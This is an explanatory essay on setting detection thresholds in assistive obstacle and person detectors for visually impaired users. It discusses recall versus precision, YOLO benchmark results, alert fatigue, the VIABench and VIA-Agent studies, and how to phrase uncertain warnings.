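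Bamdad, Günther and Darvishy (2026), in *Navigating Independence*, asked 42 visually impaired people at what heights they risked collisions. Head height was the most common answer, chosen by 32, while 17 chose ground level. The sample was small, English-speaking and recruited online. Still, the answers suggest that a detector used alongside a cane can acceptably miss some benches, but that it may be the user's only protection against hanging signs.

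A second chance to detect an obstacle is useful only if it comes early enough for the person to react. Of the 32 people in the same survey who used digital aids, 18 said they had enough time to react only sometimes, rarely or never. Suppose a camera photographs a bench from 5, 4, 3 and 2 metres, the detector has an independent 34% chance of recognising it in each photo, and the walker needs a metre to stop. With no delay, she gets a warning in time to stop 81% of the time. If each warning takes 2.8 seconds and she walks at a metre per second, only the first two photos can help, and the figure falls to 56%.

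VIA-Agent, a phone assistant that watches live video and talks to its user, has a median response time of 2.8 seconds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who built it, report in *Sighted by Default* (2026) that one response in twenty took longer than 7.9 seconds. They state that by "real-time" they do not mean sub-second obstacle avoidance. One of the 15 blind and low-vision people they had interviewed beforehand wanted obstacle warnings accurate to half a second.

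The last condition is that the user knows how often the detector's silence is wrong. Apple's warning not to rely on its people detection for navigation is useful but not enough, and the user's own experience may mislead her. If she learns to trust silence in the quiet building, where it is usually right, it will usually be wrong in the busy corridor, and she may not find out.

Greeting people can meet these conditions, and so can warning a user about ground obstacles if she keeps using her cane. Keeping a distance from other people meets them only when the other person is audible or still far enough away for the detector to try again. Warnings about quiet electric cars or hanging signs often fail them. Checking that one is alone always fails the last condition, because the user takes silence to mean that nobody is there.

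### The case for putting recall first

*ROD-Dataset* argues the opposite for obstacle detectors, on the grounds that a false alarm gives the user an unnecessary vibration or spoken alert, which she can ignore, while after a miss she walks into the obstacle. The paper puts it as "precision governs annoyance, recall governs safety". It also prefers recall to mean average precision, which penalizes badly placed boxes, because a roughly drawn box is good enough for a warning.

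Its test uses 1,629 images with 2,372 labelled objects of 25 types. The six detectors are small versions of successive generations of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Mean average precision | Recall for people | Recall for motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 90.8% | 87.0% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 76.1% |
| YOLOv9t | 90.4% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 81.9% | 73.0% |
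| YOLOv10n | 91.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 67.6% |
| YOLO11n | 91.5% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 81.7% | 70.3% |
| YOLO12n | 89.9% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% | 78.4% |
| YOLO26n | 92.5% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

YOLOv9t has the highest mean average precision, but YOLO12n misses the fewest obstacles. For every 1,000 obstacles, YOLO12n finds about 13 more than YOLO26n and raises about 29 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice of the two if a miss is more than roughly 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, which few people would dispute when the obstacle is a motorcycle.

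The type of obstacle matters far more than the choice of detector. All six detectors found every dog, fire hydrant and traffic barrel in the test, but on average they found only 66% of dustbins and 73% of motorcycles. The paper's explanation is that hydrants look much alike, whereas dustbins vary between cities. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, since the collection has 1,549 dustbins and only 255 hydrants. The perfect scores are less certain than they look. The test has only 19 traffic barrels, so a detector that misses 15% of barrels would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

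The threshold of 0.25 does not fit the paper's argument. If the scores were accurate probabilities, 0.25 would be the best choice when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. Walking into a motorcycle is surely worse than three unnecessary vibrations. The paper fixes the threshold to compare the detectors fairly and notes that a finished product could use a lower one.

The precision figures are also a poor guide to how often such a product would interrupt its user. The researchers discarded images from the public collections if no labelled object remained, so the test probably contains few, if any, clear pavements on which the detector could raise a false alarm.

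### When alerts never stop

When a miss is weighted very heavily, the cost rule can lead to a device that nobody would wear. In the obstacle row of the earlier table, a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms. At 5% prevalence, the best threshold under the normal model gives a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 72%. At one frame a second, the user would hear a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds.

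The claim that users can ignore false alarms is therefore the weak point in the argument for recall. All seven researchers behind *ROD-Dataset* also worked on the review by Zandi and colleagues, which describes continuous alerts as a critical design problem. Such alerts can saturate the hearing a user needs for traffic and echoes, mask the sound of an approaching car, and measurably impair her navigation. False alarms also lower the recall she gets in practice, because she starts to ignore correct alerts too (the cry-wolf effect).

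Correct alerts take attention too. Ling and Sheng's version of the rule can include this by subtracting the burden of a correct alert from the burden of a miss. If a false alarm and a miss are equally burdensome and a correct alert is half as burdensome, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If hearing the alert is more burdensome than missing the target, as could easily be true the tenth time the same person is announced, it is best never to give the alert.

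*VIABench* tests whether models can warn people at the right moment and otherwise stay quiet. To build it, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 47 hours of first-person video, most of it recorded by visually impaired people. Annotators marked the period in which a warning would be useful. A model's score depends on whether it speaks within that period and on how well its message matches the annotators' description.

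| Model | Obstacle events with a timely alert | Obstacle score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not reported | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 16.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 37.0% | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 39.6% | 7.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 16.6% | 4.3 |
| LiveCC | 71.7% | 2.9 |

LiveCC, which is designed for live video, would rank first in the table on recall alone, but it has the worst score. Liu and colleagues explain that it narrates almost continuously, so it is usually speaking when an obstacle comes up, but often about something else.

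These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-5 and Gemini also had to judge single frames without the preceding video, which makes it harder to tell whether the user is about to walk into something. The scores are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current models can do.

### Saying "not sure"

A detector can have two thresholds instead of one. Above the higher threshold it reports a person, and between the two it says there may be one.

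VIA-Agent similarly instructs its underlying model to state claims about a scene that it is confident about, hedge important ones it is less sure of, and replace the weakest with a message such as "I cannot clearly identify this". Zhao and colleagues tested it with nine blind and low-vision people who had to find their way to places and pick out objects. VIA-Agent's confident statements were right 96% of the time and its hedged ones 81%. When identifying objects, it made confident errors about 3% of the time, compared with about 11% for Doubao, a general-purpose assistant that also handles live video. Participants rated their trust in VIA-Agent at 6.2 out of 7 and in Doubao at 5.1.

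In a cluttered indoor setting, removing the hedging and filtering lowered trust to 4.7 and increased the average time to reach the destination from 96 to 127 seconds, so the caution did not slow people down. The 81% figure is also an argument against silence, because an assistant that kept quiet whenever it was unsure would have withheld many correct statements. However, the accuracy figures cover only what the assistant said, not how often it left out something the user needed.

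Showing uncertainty may also help people learn when to trust a system. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 sighted pharmacists checked filled medicine bottles with an imperfect AI aid, and half also saw a chart of its uncertainty. Compared with the other half, their trust rose more when the aid approved a correct drug and fell more when it approved a wrong one. But the pharmacists could inspect every bottle and learned after each decision whether they had been right, and a blind wearer often has neither advantage.

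The wording of a "maybe" has to depend on where the detector is used. The running detector could keep its present threshold for "person ahead" and say "maybe someone ahead" for lower scores, down to the threshold where the false-alarm rate is 20%. Under the normal model, the new message would be right 98% of the time in the busy corridor and about 10% of the time in the quiet building. Elkan proves that a probability can be converted from one prevalence to another by multiplying the odds once, provided that occupied and empty frames look the same in both places. A score that corresponds to a 25% chance of a person where half the frames are occupied corresponds to 86% in the busy corridor and 1.7% in the quiet building.

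### Thresholds for different people and distances

Since people and uses differ, the user could choose the threshold. With a simple slider, she would tend to move it towards silence, because she seldom learns of a miss. Settings named after uses, such as "greeting" and "am I alone?", would let her choose by purpose. Each could have a label describing its effect in plain terms, for example that the detector announces about one person in three.

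The threshold could also change with distance. A miss matters less when the person is far away, because the detector will probably get more chances to detect them. If four more frames are still to come, each with an independent 34% chance of a hit, the chance that all four fail is 19%, so a miss now is only 19% as bad as missing the person altogether. If a false alarm and missing the person altogether are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.84 now and falls to 0.5 for the last useful frame.

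A detector can reasonably wait until it is sure before announcing someone at the far end of a corridor, but it should speak on weaker evidence as they come near. It does not need an accurate distance estimate, since the size of a possible face or body in the picture gives a rough one. If a person missed in one frame is likely to be missed in the next, later frames help less and the early threshold should be lower than 0.84.
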